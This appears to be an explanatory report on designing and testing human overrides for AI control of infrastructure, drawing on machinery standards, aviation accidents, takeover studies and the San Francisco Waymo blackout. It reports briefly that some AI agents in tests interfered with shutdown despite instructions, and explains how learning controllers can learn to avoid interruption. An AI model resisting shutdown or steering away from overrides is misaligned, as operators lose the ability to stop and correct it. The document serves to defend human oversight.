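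A single human action must trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. After a stop, no start command can take effect until somebody deliberately resets the button, and the reset must not itself restart the machine.

ISO also treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards, never a substitute for them. For example, a saw without a blade guard is still unsafe even if it has an emergency stop. Green similarly criticizes governments that use human oversight to excuse a flawed algorithm.

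Each button normally stops the whole machine. Designers can divide the machine into sections if stopping everything at once would add hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, but people must be able to tell which section each button stops. A city would need similar divisions for its traffic signals, so that an engineer worried about one junction doesn't have to put the whole city on a fixed plan.

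IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery* (2016), is a standard for the electrical equipment of machines that distinguishes three categories of stop. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them.

- Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts immediately. This suits a small conveyor belt, which friction halts almost at once.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has stopped, then cuts it. A heavy centrifuge might coast for minutes without power, so its motor brakes it first.
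- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on. A robot arm might pause like this while a worker loads the next part, with its motors holding it in position.

Universal Robots' *Glossary* shows how the choice of stop category can affect a single machine. In a category 0 stop, each joint of the company's robot arm brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it comes to rest. According to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine.

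Both standards cover machinery, so they apply to power networks and traffic signals only by analogy. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to stop in a safe state but doesn't use these categories.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

Emergency stops in categories 0 and 1 both end with the power off. Cutting power can work when the danger comes from the machine's movement, but not always. Leuze, which makes industrial sensors, warns that a vertical axis without a brake can drop under gravity after the compressed air has been shut off safely. ISO 13850 excludes machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Much infrastructure is like this, because the equipment is there to hold back a hazard.

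If staff cut power to a road tunnel's ventilation fan while traffic is still inside, exhaust fumes build up around the people the staff meant to protect. A better fallback is to run the fan at a fixed speed, regardless of the AI's commands, until the tunnel is empty.

A lift's brakes clamp on when the power goes off, so it shouldn't fall. But if it stops between floors, the passengers are stuck, and one of them may need a doctor. If the lift can still move safely, the override should take it slowly to the nearest floor, open the doors and hold it there.

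The underpass pump is the simplest case. Its safe state during a storm is "on", so pressing a conventional stop button would flood the road faster than the AI's mistake would.

Operators of equipment like this need two separate, clearly labeled controls. One disconnects the AI and leaves the equipment running on its fallback. The other stops the equipment, for instance when a worker's sleeve catches in the fan. With only the second control, staff who distrust the AI could disconnect it only by stopping the ventilation.

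### Handing control over, and handing it back

A fallback can be perfectly sound and still do damage in the first few seconds. Suppose the hall's fallback is a conventional controller that sets the heating valve by

u = K × e + I

Here u is the valve position, e is how far the room is below its set-point, K is how strongly the controller reacts to that gap, and I is the correction the controller has built up from past gaps. Suppose the AI has left the valve 60% open, the room is 1 °C too cold, and K is 10 percentage points per degree. If I starts at 50, the fallback also sets the valve to 60%, so the valve doesn't move when control transfers.

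But the fallback may have been adding up the gap for hours while the AI had control and nothing it calculated reached the valve. If I has grown to 100, the formula gives 110% and the valve jumps fully open. In a hall this wastes some heat. In a long water main, a sudden valve movement can cause a pressure surge that bursts the pipe. Engineers prevent the jump by setting I, at the moment of transfer, to

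I = u_now − K × e

This is called bumpless transfer.

A smooth switch to the fallback delays the correction, because the fallback starts from the position that was wrong. If the fallback in the hall had the same speed limit as the hotel valves that Ali and colleagues describe, it would take 50 minutes to fully open a closed valve, nearly all of the hall's 58 minutes. A fallback therefore needs its own speed limit, based on how fast the equipment can safely move.

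The fallback also needs testing. If nobody has run it since installation, it may depend on a sensor that a contractor has removed. CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to test an AI system on purpose-built test equipment, then on realistic systems with real hardware, and only then in live use. Operators could put the fallback through the same stages, then run the building on it for an ordinary day each season.

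Bainbridge advises that staff regularly run the process by hand. They should also practise the handover, when they need to read the state of the plant, tell colleagues who now has control, and make a first adjustment that doesn't overshoot. CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's actions under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. During a handover, staff could then see at once which recent valve movements the AI made.

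Returning to AI control needs as much care as leaving it. Separate thresholds for leaving and resuming AI control prevent the repeated switching that Mushkani's rule might allow. Traffic lights could switch to the fixed plan when the median pedestrian wait exceeds 60 seconds, but return to AI control only after the median wait has stayed below 50 seconds for half an hour and an engineer has confirmed that the fault is fixed. The AI could run in shadow mode during that half hour so the engineer can see what it would have done.

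### Independence

A person must be able to trigger the fallback even when the control software, network or power supply has failed. An on-screen stop button in the building's control software won't work if the software freezes. A stop command sent through the cloud won't arrive if the network is down, and an electric release won't open during a power cut unless it has a battery.

The arithmetic shows why sharing even one component matters so much. Suppose a controller has F dangerous faults a year, a share s of them also disables the override, and the override fails in a fraction r of the remaining cases. The number of faults a year that nobody can override is

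F × (s + (1 − s) × r)

If an AI system has one dangerous fault a year and its independent override fails once in 100 uses, staff will face a fault without a working override about once a century. If the AI and the override share a network, and network failures cause 20% of the dangerous faults and also disable the override, this will happen about every five years. Making the override button more reliable would barely help, because nearly all of the risk comes from the shared network.

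In the hall, an independent override could be a wall switch that physically disconnects the AI's output and connects a thermostat with its own temperature sensor. Engineers often wire stop circuits so that current flows continuously and any break, such as a cut cable, triggers the stop rather than silently disabling it. At the underpass, a break in the wire should start the pump instead.

An override's independence from the AI matters more when the AI can write code or change settings, because it may be able to alter the stop mechanism. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some AI agents interfered with attempts to shut them down, in some cases despite explicit instructions to allow shutdown. An operator shouldn't count an instruction to the agent as an override, and should keep the stop switch where the agent's software can't reach it.

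### Controllers that learn from being overridden

Overrides can distort what a learning controller learns, even if it has no access to the switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. This reduces the reward the robot gets from going out, so it may learn to stay indoors even on dry days, when its owner still wants it to go outside.

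Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning and SARSA are two standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. Both keep an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning target = r + γ × (value of the best next action)

SARSA target = r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

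Here r is the reward just received, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. As an invented example, suppose going outside earns 1 immediately, the best next action is worth 10, a shutdown is worth 4, and γ is 0.9. Q-learning gives going outside a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, however often somebody shuts the robot down. If shutdowns happen half the time, what follows is worth 7 on average, so SARSA's target averages 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3. If sorting boxes indoors is worth 8, the Q-learning robot goes outside and the SARSA robot stays in.

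Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do, so that it learns neither to avoid them nor to seek them. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions and that ordinary SARSA lacks it. A SARSA controller in a building might therefore learn to prefer settings that staff are less likely to override, even if the designers' objective favours others. A small change gives SARSA the property. Its learning target must use the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one the interruption forced on it.

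The proof covers a simplified setting with a limited number of situations, all of which the agent must keep exploring indefinitely. The agent must also run uninterrupted often enough to learn what would have happened without an interruption. No building can meet these conditions, and the proof doesn't automatically extend to controllers that use neural networks. Many operators could avoid most of the problem by training the controller beforehand and turning off learning while it is in use, though the problem could return when they retrain the controller on records that include overrides.

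A safely interruptible controller also has a drawback in the community centre. It doesn't treat the caretaker's override as evidence that the schedule was wrong, so somebody has to correct the schedule or the objective separately. This seems the better arrangement, because a person decides whether the override was a correction or a one-off exception, but it works only if the operator reviews the overrides.

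### Misuse, and locks that are too tight

Poland's Radio-stop is a very independent override because its radio signal stops trains in the area without passing through any central control software. But the analogue version can't reliably distinguish a railway worker's signal from an impostor's. In August 2023, false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains over one weekend, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* reported that another 25 trains in four regions stopped the following Tuesday, and that police had arrested two men, one of them a serving police officer.

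Ireneusz Merchel, then head of the rail network operator, played down the danger. In Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, he said the dispatcher and the driver check each signal immediately, and trains move again within minutes of a false one. These checks are a good way to limit the damage, but stopping a train in the wrong place can be dangerous. In April 2025, Poland's internal security agency (ABW, 2025) announced the arrest of a man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year. The agency said he had created a risk of a major transport disaster.

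The railway couldn't switch off Radio-stop, because drivers still needed it. The infrastructure ministry told parliament in January 2025 that the operator was replacing 500 old radio sets with models that could handle a harder-to-imitate alarm signal (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The operator planned to start studying such a signal that year, and train companies would have to accept it before it came into use. A lasting fix depends on digital radio, which lets the railway encode the signal.

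PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) says digital radio came into full use on the first lines in December 2025 and would cover about 1,500 km from March 2026. The ministry had described a project of about 13,800 km, so most of the work remained. The operator says the new system greatly reduces the risk of false alarms, but gives no figures. The rollout is slow partly because an alarm protects people only if every train nearby can receive it.

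An override can also be locked so tightly that people can't use it when they need it, and the person in danger is often the least likely to have a password. If the hall's wall switch is in a locked cabinet and the caretaker has the key at home, the lock that prevents misuse also stops anyone in the hall from using the switch. A duty engineer who needs a code sent to her phone can't log in during a power cut that has also taken out the phone network.

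An override needs stricter access controls if misuse could do more harm. The one-hour heating button suggested earlier for the hall needs no password, because misuse would do little harm. A control that reconnects a street during a power shortage could overload the network, so only identified staff should be able to use it. For overrides that fall between these two, an operator can let people act first and check afterwards, with an immediate alert to the control room and a record of every use. A physical button also limits misuse, because someone has to be in the building to press it, whereas a radio or internet command can come from almost anywhere.

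### A checklist, and what remains in dispute

An auditor can test each of these conditions, but should use a simulator or out-of-service equipment for any test that could endanger someone.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Staff can act within the time to harm | Introduce simulated faults without warning, on every shift, and time each stage |
| The override leads to a safe state | Trigger it in every operating mode, including with a lift between floors and a sump nearly full |
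| The transfer causes no dangerous jump | Switch to the fallback at high and low load and record the equipment's movements |
| Staff can run the system by hand | Have the people on the rota run it without the AI for several hours |
| Automation returns only when somebody intends it | Reset the override and check that nothing restarts, then hold a reading near its threshold and watch for repeated switching |
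| The override is independent | Freeze the software, disconnect the network and cut the main supply, separately and then together, and use the override each time |
| Overrides don't distort learning | Train two copies in simulation, one with overrides and one without, and compare their behaviour when nobody intervenes |
| The people who need it can use it | Ask someone who has never seen it to find and use it in the dark |
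| Others can't easily abuse it | Hire a security team to imitate a genuine command, and time the recovery from a false one |

People who want operators to take back control, those who want powers for residents, and those who want to limit human override could all accept most of this list. They would disagree about what to do when a system fails the time test. Supporters of operator control would probably enlarge the sump to give staff more time, while those who distrust human override would fit the float switch and stop relying on staff.

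They also disagree about who needs to be able to use the override. An operator might test it only with duty engineers, while an advocate for the evening group would test it with an 80-year-old who has never seen the control panel. The advocate might also dispute when harm begins. A traffic department could start counting at the first collision, whereas parents might say harm begins when the wait is long enough for children to cross on red.

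The other dispute is over whether an override should outrank every limit. Under ISO's compromise, an emergency stop overrides all other functions but must leave protective ones intact. This works well for stopping a machine, but it doesn't settle whether someone should be able to take manual control and go past a limit, as Rogers wanted for airline pilots, because the protective function is what they want to override.

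## Whether people intervene in time and improve the result

An override can pass every engineering test and still make results worse, because the person using it may stop good decisions and let bad ones through. Its net effect depends on how often that person is wrong and how well the controller performs on its own.

### How often an overseer can be wrong

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that works for a person but doesn't know exactly what the person wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. The paper proves that if the person always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting, because the person stops harmful actions and allows the rest.

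Real people make mistakes, and some invented figures show how many they can afford. Suppose an AI controller's action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Letting it act unchecked is worth, on average,

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

A perfect overseer stops the harmful actions, which raises the average to 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, the average is

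9 × (1 − e) − 5 × e = 9 − 14e

This is better than 4 only if e is below 5/14, or about 0.36.

An overseer can therefore be wrong a third of the time and still help, but a better controller needs a more accurate overseer. If only one action in 100 is harmful, leaving the controller alone is worth 9.4, and the overseer has to be wrong less than about 5% of the time to help. An overseer who is wrong 20% of the time would improve the first controller's results but worsen the second's. Bainbridge objected to asking people to check a computer that decides better than they do, and that objection is much stronger for the second controller.

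The two kinds of mistake also have different costs. If the overseer stops a share f of the good actions and lets through a share m of the harmful ones, the average is

9 × (1 − f) − 5 × m

The average score is 4 with no overseer or with one who never intervenes. An overseer who stops only a fifth of the harmful actions raises it to 5 if they never stop a good one, but lowers it to 3.2 if they also stop a fifth of the good ones. An overseer who intervenes only when sure does little direct harm, although Green would point out that their presence may persuade a city to accept a worse controller.

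Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a fallible person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. Under their formula, someone who wrongly stops 27% of the actions worth +10 would let through fewer than 1% of those worth −50. This seems optimistic for infrastructure, where stress and unfamiliar readings tend to come when the stakes are highest. Their example of a bad overseer is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have an off switch because a toddler's reasoning is limited. They add that the same argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

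The model covers a single decision, and the robot waits for as long as the person needs. Real equipment often keeps moving while a person decides. If an overseer recognises 80% of the harmful actions but tries to stop half of those too late, the overseer prevents only 40% of the harmful actions.

Fatigue also matters because it changes e over the course of a day. Suppose staff err 10% of the time by day and 40% at night. If the shifts are equal, they average 25%, which is below the threshold, and their oversight is worth 5.5 on average. But at night it is worth only 3.4, less than leaving the controller alone.

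The person is also the robot's only source of information about what is wanted. Waiting for a person might be less useful for a controller that could check a second sensor.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Approved* (2020). Both involved MCAS, software that Boeing added so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s at steep angles of attack. MCAS was conventional software, not AI, but it used readings from an angle-of-attack sensor to move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, without the pilots' approval. When the sensor gave a false reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Pilots could disconnect it with two cut-out switches, and three crews who faced the fault had very different results.

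The first crew, who flew a Lion Air aircraft in Indonesia the night before it crashed, used the switches and landed safely, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. But the captain's written report mentioned only the warnings on his display. He left out the nose-down movements and the switches he had used to stop them (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). The maintenance engineer therefore didn't realise how serious the fault was, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

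The second crew didn't use the switches, and crashed less than 13 minutes after take-off on 29 October 2018. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives the official account in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the investigators found Boeing had expected a crew to deal correctly with a malfunction within three seconds, although these pilots didn't know MCAS existed. Boeing's simulator tests had never included MCAS activating several times in a row.

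The third crew took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. They knew about the switches, and according to The Seattle Times they used them 35 seconds after MCAS took over. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* gives the time as 05:40:37, from the cockpit transcript in Ethiopia's final report. The switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser where MCAS had moved it, so the pilots had to turn it by hand with a wheel in the cockpit. Both strained at the wheel, but it didn't work.

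Investigators still disagree about whether this crew could have recovered. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thinks it could have. According to AINonline (2022), the NTSB says the control forces would have stayed manageable even after the cut-out if the pilots had raised the nose enough with the electric trim, a powered adjustment of the stabiliser. French investigators also criticised the crew for not reducing thrust, because the extra speed increased those forces, according to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*.

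The crew had received written instructions after the first crash but no formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The French investigators noted that the airline had sent the information through an electronic system that couldn't check whether pilots had understood it. It is hard to be confident that a crew prepared this way will do the steps in the right order, and if they cut the power too early, they can't turn the wheel.

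The FAA's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and the amount of control it had over the stabiliser among the safety issues. According to AVweb's *737 MAX*, the corrections made MCAS use both sensors and limited its nose-down commands, and an alert for when the sensors disagree became standard. All MAX pilots also had to train in a simulator. Most of these changes made the pilots' task easier by reducing how much they had to correct. The FAA lifted its ban on flying the aircraft on 18 November 2020, about 20 months after the crash in Ethiopia.

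### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes a single air traffic controller in Zurich covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had removed the visual collision warning from his screen and cut off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres.

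Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and gives pilots instructions for avoiding them. The instructions are coordinated so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The times come from the BFU's report.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A warning system alerts an air traffic controller in Karlsruhe, who tries to telephone Zurich and can't get through |
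| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The air traffic controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but he doesn't notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

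The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS and the Tupolev's pilots followed the air traffic controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

That crew had little reason to think they were breaking a rule. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. They had 36 seconds to resolve the contradiction. The safety of their choice also depended on the other aircraft, because TCAS had very likely just given it the opposite instruction. The controller had no display of what TCAS was advising.

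In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS whatever air traffic control said, unless doing so was too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) changed its rules to give TCAS priority in November 2003, according to *Überlingen* on the aviation site MiGFlug. Japanese investigators had asked for the same change after a near-collision in 2001. The BFU also recommended keeping at least two controllers on active duty in Zurich at all times and adding a data link to show controllers what TCAS has advised.

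On the 737 MAX, the software was acting on a false reading and the pilots needed to overrule it. Regulators responded by weakening the automation. At Überlingen, the automatic advice was right and the air traffic controller's instruction came too late, so regulators gave the automatic advice priority. Either accident alone is therefore weak evidence for a general rule about whether people or software should have final authority.

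Accident reports can't establish how often people override a system successfully, because investigators study crashes and a successful override usually leaves no public record. Few people would have heard of the Lion Air crew who used the cut-out switches if the same aircraft hadn't crashed the next morning.

### Takeover times in automated cars

Experiments can count successful interventions as well as failures. Many of them study conditionally automated cars, in which the driver may watch a film but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

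In one analysis in the review, the average intervention time across 520 cases from the literature was 2.72 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres in that time. The averages of the individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another set of 1,143 cases, from four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. According to the review, results from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

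A system designed around the average takeover time will give the slowest drivers too little notice. Suppose 90 drivers take 2 seconds each to take over and ten take 9.2 seconds (invented figures). The average is 2.72 seconds, but even seven seconds' notice is too short for one driver in ten. Experiments commonly allow seven seconds, and one study in the review found that this may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers.

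Drivers still need time to make the car safe after their first input. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* tested 30 people in 18 simulated scenarios and found an average reaction time of 3.12 seconds. The distance to the car in front and how that car changed speed had no significant effect on reaction time, but they affected how long drivers then took to control the situation. Liang and colleagues calculate that the notice periods recommended in earlier studies leave an average of six seconds after the driver has taken over.

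Drivers who get too little notice to take over from an automated car can react quickly but poorly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. More notice helps only up to a point, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real cars issued a takeover request only about half a second before leaving their lane. Hardly anyone could respond in time. A driver watching the road might notice the problem before the request, but then the request would add nothing.

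These takeover times are a lower bound for infrastructure, because the car alerts the driver to take over, while control-room staff may have to notice and diagnose a problem themselves. Boeing's MCAS flight-control software also gave pilots no alert to take over.

### People and AI deciding together

Taking over in time helps only if the person then makes a better decision than the machine would have made. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

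This fits the earlier calculation, in which an overseer who improves a poor controller's results makes a good controller's results worse. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI in them is old, and few resemble a control room where people have minutes to prevent a flood. They also measure task performance, which may leave out other reasons to keep a person involved, such as having someone who can be held responsible.

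Control-room experiments are closer to the work of controlling infrastructure. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Both groups had on-screen procedures for handling faults. One group also had an AI panel that identified the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded and suggested what to do. Comparing the groups can show whether the advice helps. To find out whether people can overrule bad advice, researchers also need to give participants bad advice and count how often they follow it.

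*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), which covers power grids, railways and air traffic, cites a proposal for a power-grid AI that alerts staff in advance when its confidence in an action is low, so that they aren't surprised by a sudden handover. This would give staff more time to intervene when low confidence is a good predictor of error. It would fail in a case like the 737 MAX, where the software could not detect that its only sensor was wrong.

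Latitude Media reports that employees of CAISO, California's grid operator, tested four AI agents for managing planned and unplanned equipment outages while the organisation was still deciding what would count as success. Deciding this before testing would be better, because otherwise the operator may end up measuring whatever the AI improves.

### RAND's simulated grid

When several organisations share a grid, one operator's decision changes the situation for the rest. RAND's working paper on this is Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. Their model has two kinds of operator: generators, which produce power, and aggregators, which buy it for groups of customers. At each step, the model picks one operator at random to change how much it produces or consumes. The probability that the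 operator chooses option a is

exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′))

Here u is the operator's payoff, the sum runs over all the operator's options, and a higher T makes the best option more likely. Even bad options have some chance of being chosen. In an invented example with two options worth 10 and 0 and a T of 0.5, the operator would choose the worse one about seven times in 1,000.

The researchers tested four advantages that AI might give an operator: more options, more frequent decisions, more reliable communications, and a higher chance of picking the best option. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each combination of advantage and adoption level, from one AI-equipped operator of each kind up to 12.

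Only the wider choice of options that AI gave operators caused problems. Operators without AI could consider only options close to what they were already doing, while those with AI could consider every option. With three AI-equipped operators of each kind, the simulated grid quickly reached its best performance and mostly stayed there. As the number of AI-equipped operators rose further, more runs dropped to a much worse state, from which the grid rarely or never recovered.

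When an operator without AI makes a bad choice, it moves only a little and the others can compensate, but an operator with AI can make a bad move so large that the next operator may not have the range to correct it. A popular article by RAND explains the decline by saying that operators without AI "struggled to make sense" of the others' moves. In the working paper, these operators are more useful, acting as a buffer that slows the swings. The simulated operators don't try to understand each other, so the simulations can't show that human confusion caused the decline.

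When the researchers restricted the AI-equipped operators to nearby options as well, the collapses stopped. The grid's score settled near −970,000, where about zero is best, compared with about −4.5 million in the bad state. The limit therefore prevented the worst outcome, but the grid performed worse than it did with a few unrestricted AI operators, when it scored about −15,000.

Tapia and colleagues recommend either human oversight or restricting AI to less critical roles. Their results support the restriction more directly than the oversight, because their model contains no overseer who can stop an action. They do suggest that a central authority might rescue the grid by coordinating several operators.

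The evidence is only suggestive. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its attempt to reproduce the results of the earlier model it builds on didn't fully succeed. The paper's model also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, which are the main reasons to worry about a real grid.

### When intervention helps and when it harms

Intervention is most likely to help when the person knows something the controller doesn't and a mistake does little harm. The caretaker in the community centre can hear whether anyone is in the hall. Suppose the controller cools an occupied hall on 5% of evenings, and a cold evening is 20 times as bad as an evening of wasted heating (invented figures). The caretaker improves the result as long as he is wrong less than about half the time, and he is probably wrong far less often than that.

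Intervening is likely to do harm when the person has less information than the machine and changes only one part of a coordinated response. The Tupolev's crew unknowingly did this. An engineer could do the same on a power network by cancelling one generator's increase in output after the software has already reduced another's. It would be safer to move both generators to the fallback together. Working remotely can give the person worse information, as with the remote assistant whose error misled a driverless car in Austin.

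Intervention is hardest when the controller is wrong and time is short. A person may be the only one who can recognise the fault, but will succeed only if the response is simple and familiar. A cut-out that stops the next bad command isn't enough if the last one left the equipment in a dangerous position. Limiting how far the controller can move the equipment is probably more useful in these cases than a faster alarm, because the limit protects people even when nobody responds.

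### The data that would settle it

Operators mostly need to record what they already do. For each override, the log should include when the first sign of trouble appeared, when staff acted, why they acted, and what happened afterwards. The AI could keep running in shadow mode after the override, and engineers could simulate what its commands would have done. This would give an estimate of f, the share of the AI's good decisions that staff stop.

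Estimating m, the share of harmful decisions that staff let through, is harder because staff don't log faults they don't notice. Operators can measure it with the same simulated faults they use to test response times, but showing that it is below 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 faults without a miss. If staff catch all of 30 faults, the true miss rate could still be almost 10% at the same confidence level. Separating the results by shift would show whether staff miss more faults on some shifts, such as at night, than the average suggests.

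The data should also include near-misses. After the Überlingen collision, the BFU recommended recording background conversation at air traffic controllers' workstations, as is already done in aircraft cockpits. Similar recordings in a utility's control room could show that someone spotted a fault but failed to persuade a colleague, as happened to the Tupolev's copilot. Staff would need assurance that managers wouldn't use the recordings to discipline them, or they might stop speaking freely.

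Overrides could be tested by experiment in slow, low-risk systems such as building heating, though not in airliners. A city could put a one-hour heating button in a random half of its community centres and leave the others with the same AI and no button. After a winter, it could compare how often occupied rooms fell below 20 °C in each group and how much energy each group used.

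## Robotaxis: whether rescuers can override a stalled fleet

When a driverless taxi blocks an ambulance, the emergency crew that needs it moved doesn't work for the company that runs it. San Francisco's emergency services faced this problem on 20 December 2025, when an electricity substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark, and hundreds of driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo were on the affected streets.

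### How the cars came to stop

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the car sometimes also asks a person to confirm that it can go, a precaution the company adopted early in its deployment. This is called remote assistance: staff at a distance advise a car that has asked for help, but the car does the driving. The car waits where it is until someone answers.

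In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators, Waymo (2026) says that traffic signals began failing around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble at first. At about 17:00, the number of requests from cars to staff rose far above normal. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 17:55. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

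The city's records show trouble much earlier. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the emergency services, describes firefighters arriving at the substation at 14:20 to find a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move it to make room for the crews behind them.

At 17:14 a dispatcher sent an ambulance, and a disabled Waymo car blocked it on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 17:28 to have the car moved, and called again at 17:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.

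A building caught fire near Grant Avenue during the same hour. The city messaged robotaxi companies at 17:32 and again at 17:37, telling them to avoid the area. By 17:43 a Waymo car was completely blocking Grant Avenue, with a fire crew stuck behind it. The dispatcher who called to have the car removed was still on hold at 17:53.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that day, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city's emergency director told a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco that the mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself and got through almost immediately. It had also taken a text message from the mayor to get a response during an emergency in June 2025. The mayor's access to executives is useful, but ambulance crews can't count on it.

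Suspending the service didn't clear the streets. The city received the most reports between 18:00 and 20:00, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. It counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

### What "over 1500" counts

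Waymo reported in its filing that the 829 cars that spent time in the blackout area between noon and 23:00 had 1,593 "stoppage events", or nearly two per car. Its regulator defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, a figure that counts each stall as a separate car.

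The figure of 1,593 is hard to interpret even as a count of stalls. Waymo says it includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, and that nobody can tell whether a car needed help without reviewing each stop. Two-minute and hour-long stops also count equally.

The county authority reports at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car manually. This fits Waymo's statement that more than 96% of the stalls ended with the car driving on, since 63 retrievals out of 1,593 stalls leave 1,530, or 96.05%. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved themselves, while the city found records of at least four.

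Emergency planners mostly need to know which street each stalled car blocked and for how long. In January 2026, Waymo refused to give the number of stalls, calling it a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later. When city supervisors asked in March how long its cars had obstructed traffic, Waymo declined to say.

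### Why the staff fell behind

A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every 100 minutes, and each request takes one staff member a minute to answer. Ten requests arrive every minute, which keeps ten staff busy. If the traffic lights fail and each car asks every five minutes, 200 requests arrive every minute and the company needs 200 staff. If it has only 20, twice what it needs on a normal day, the backlog grows by 180 requests a minute.

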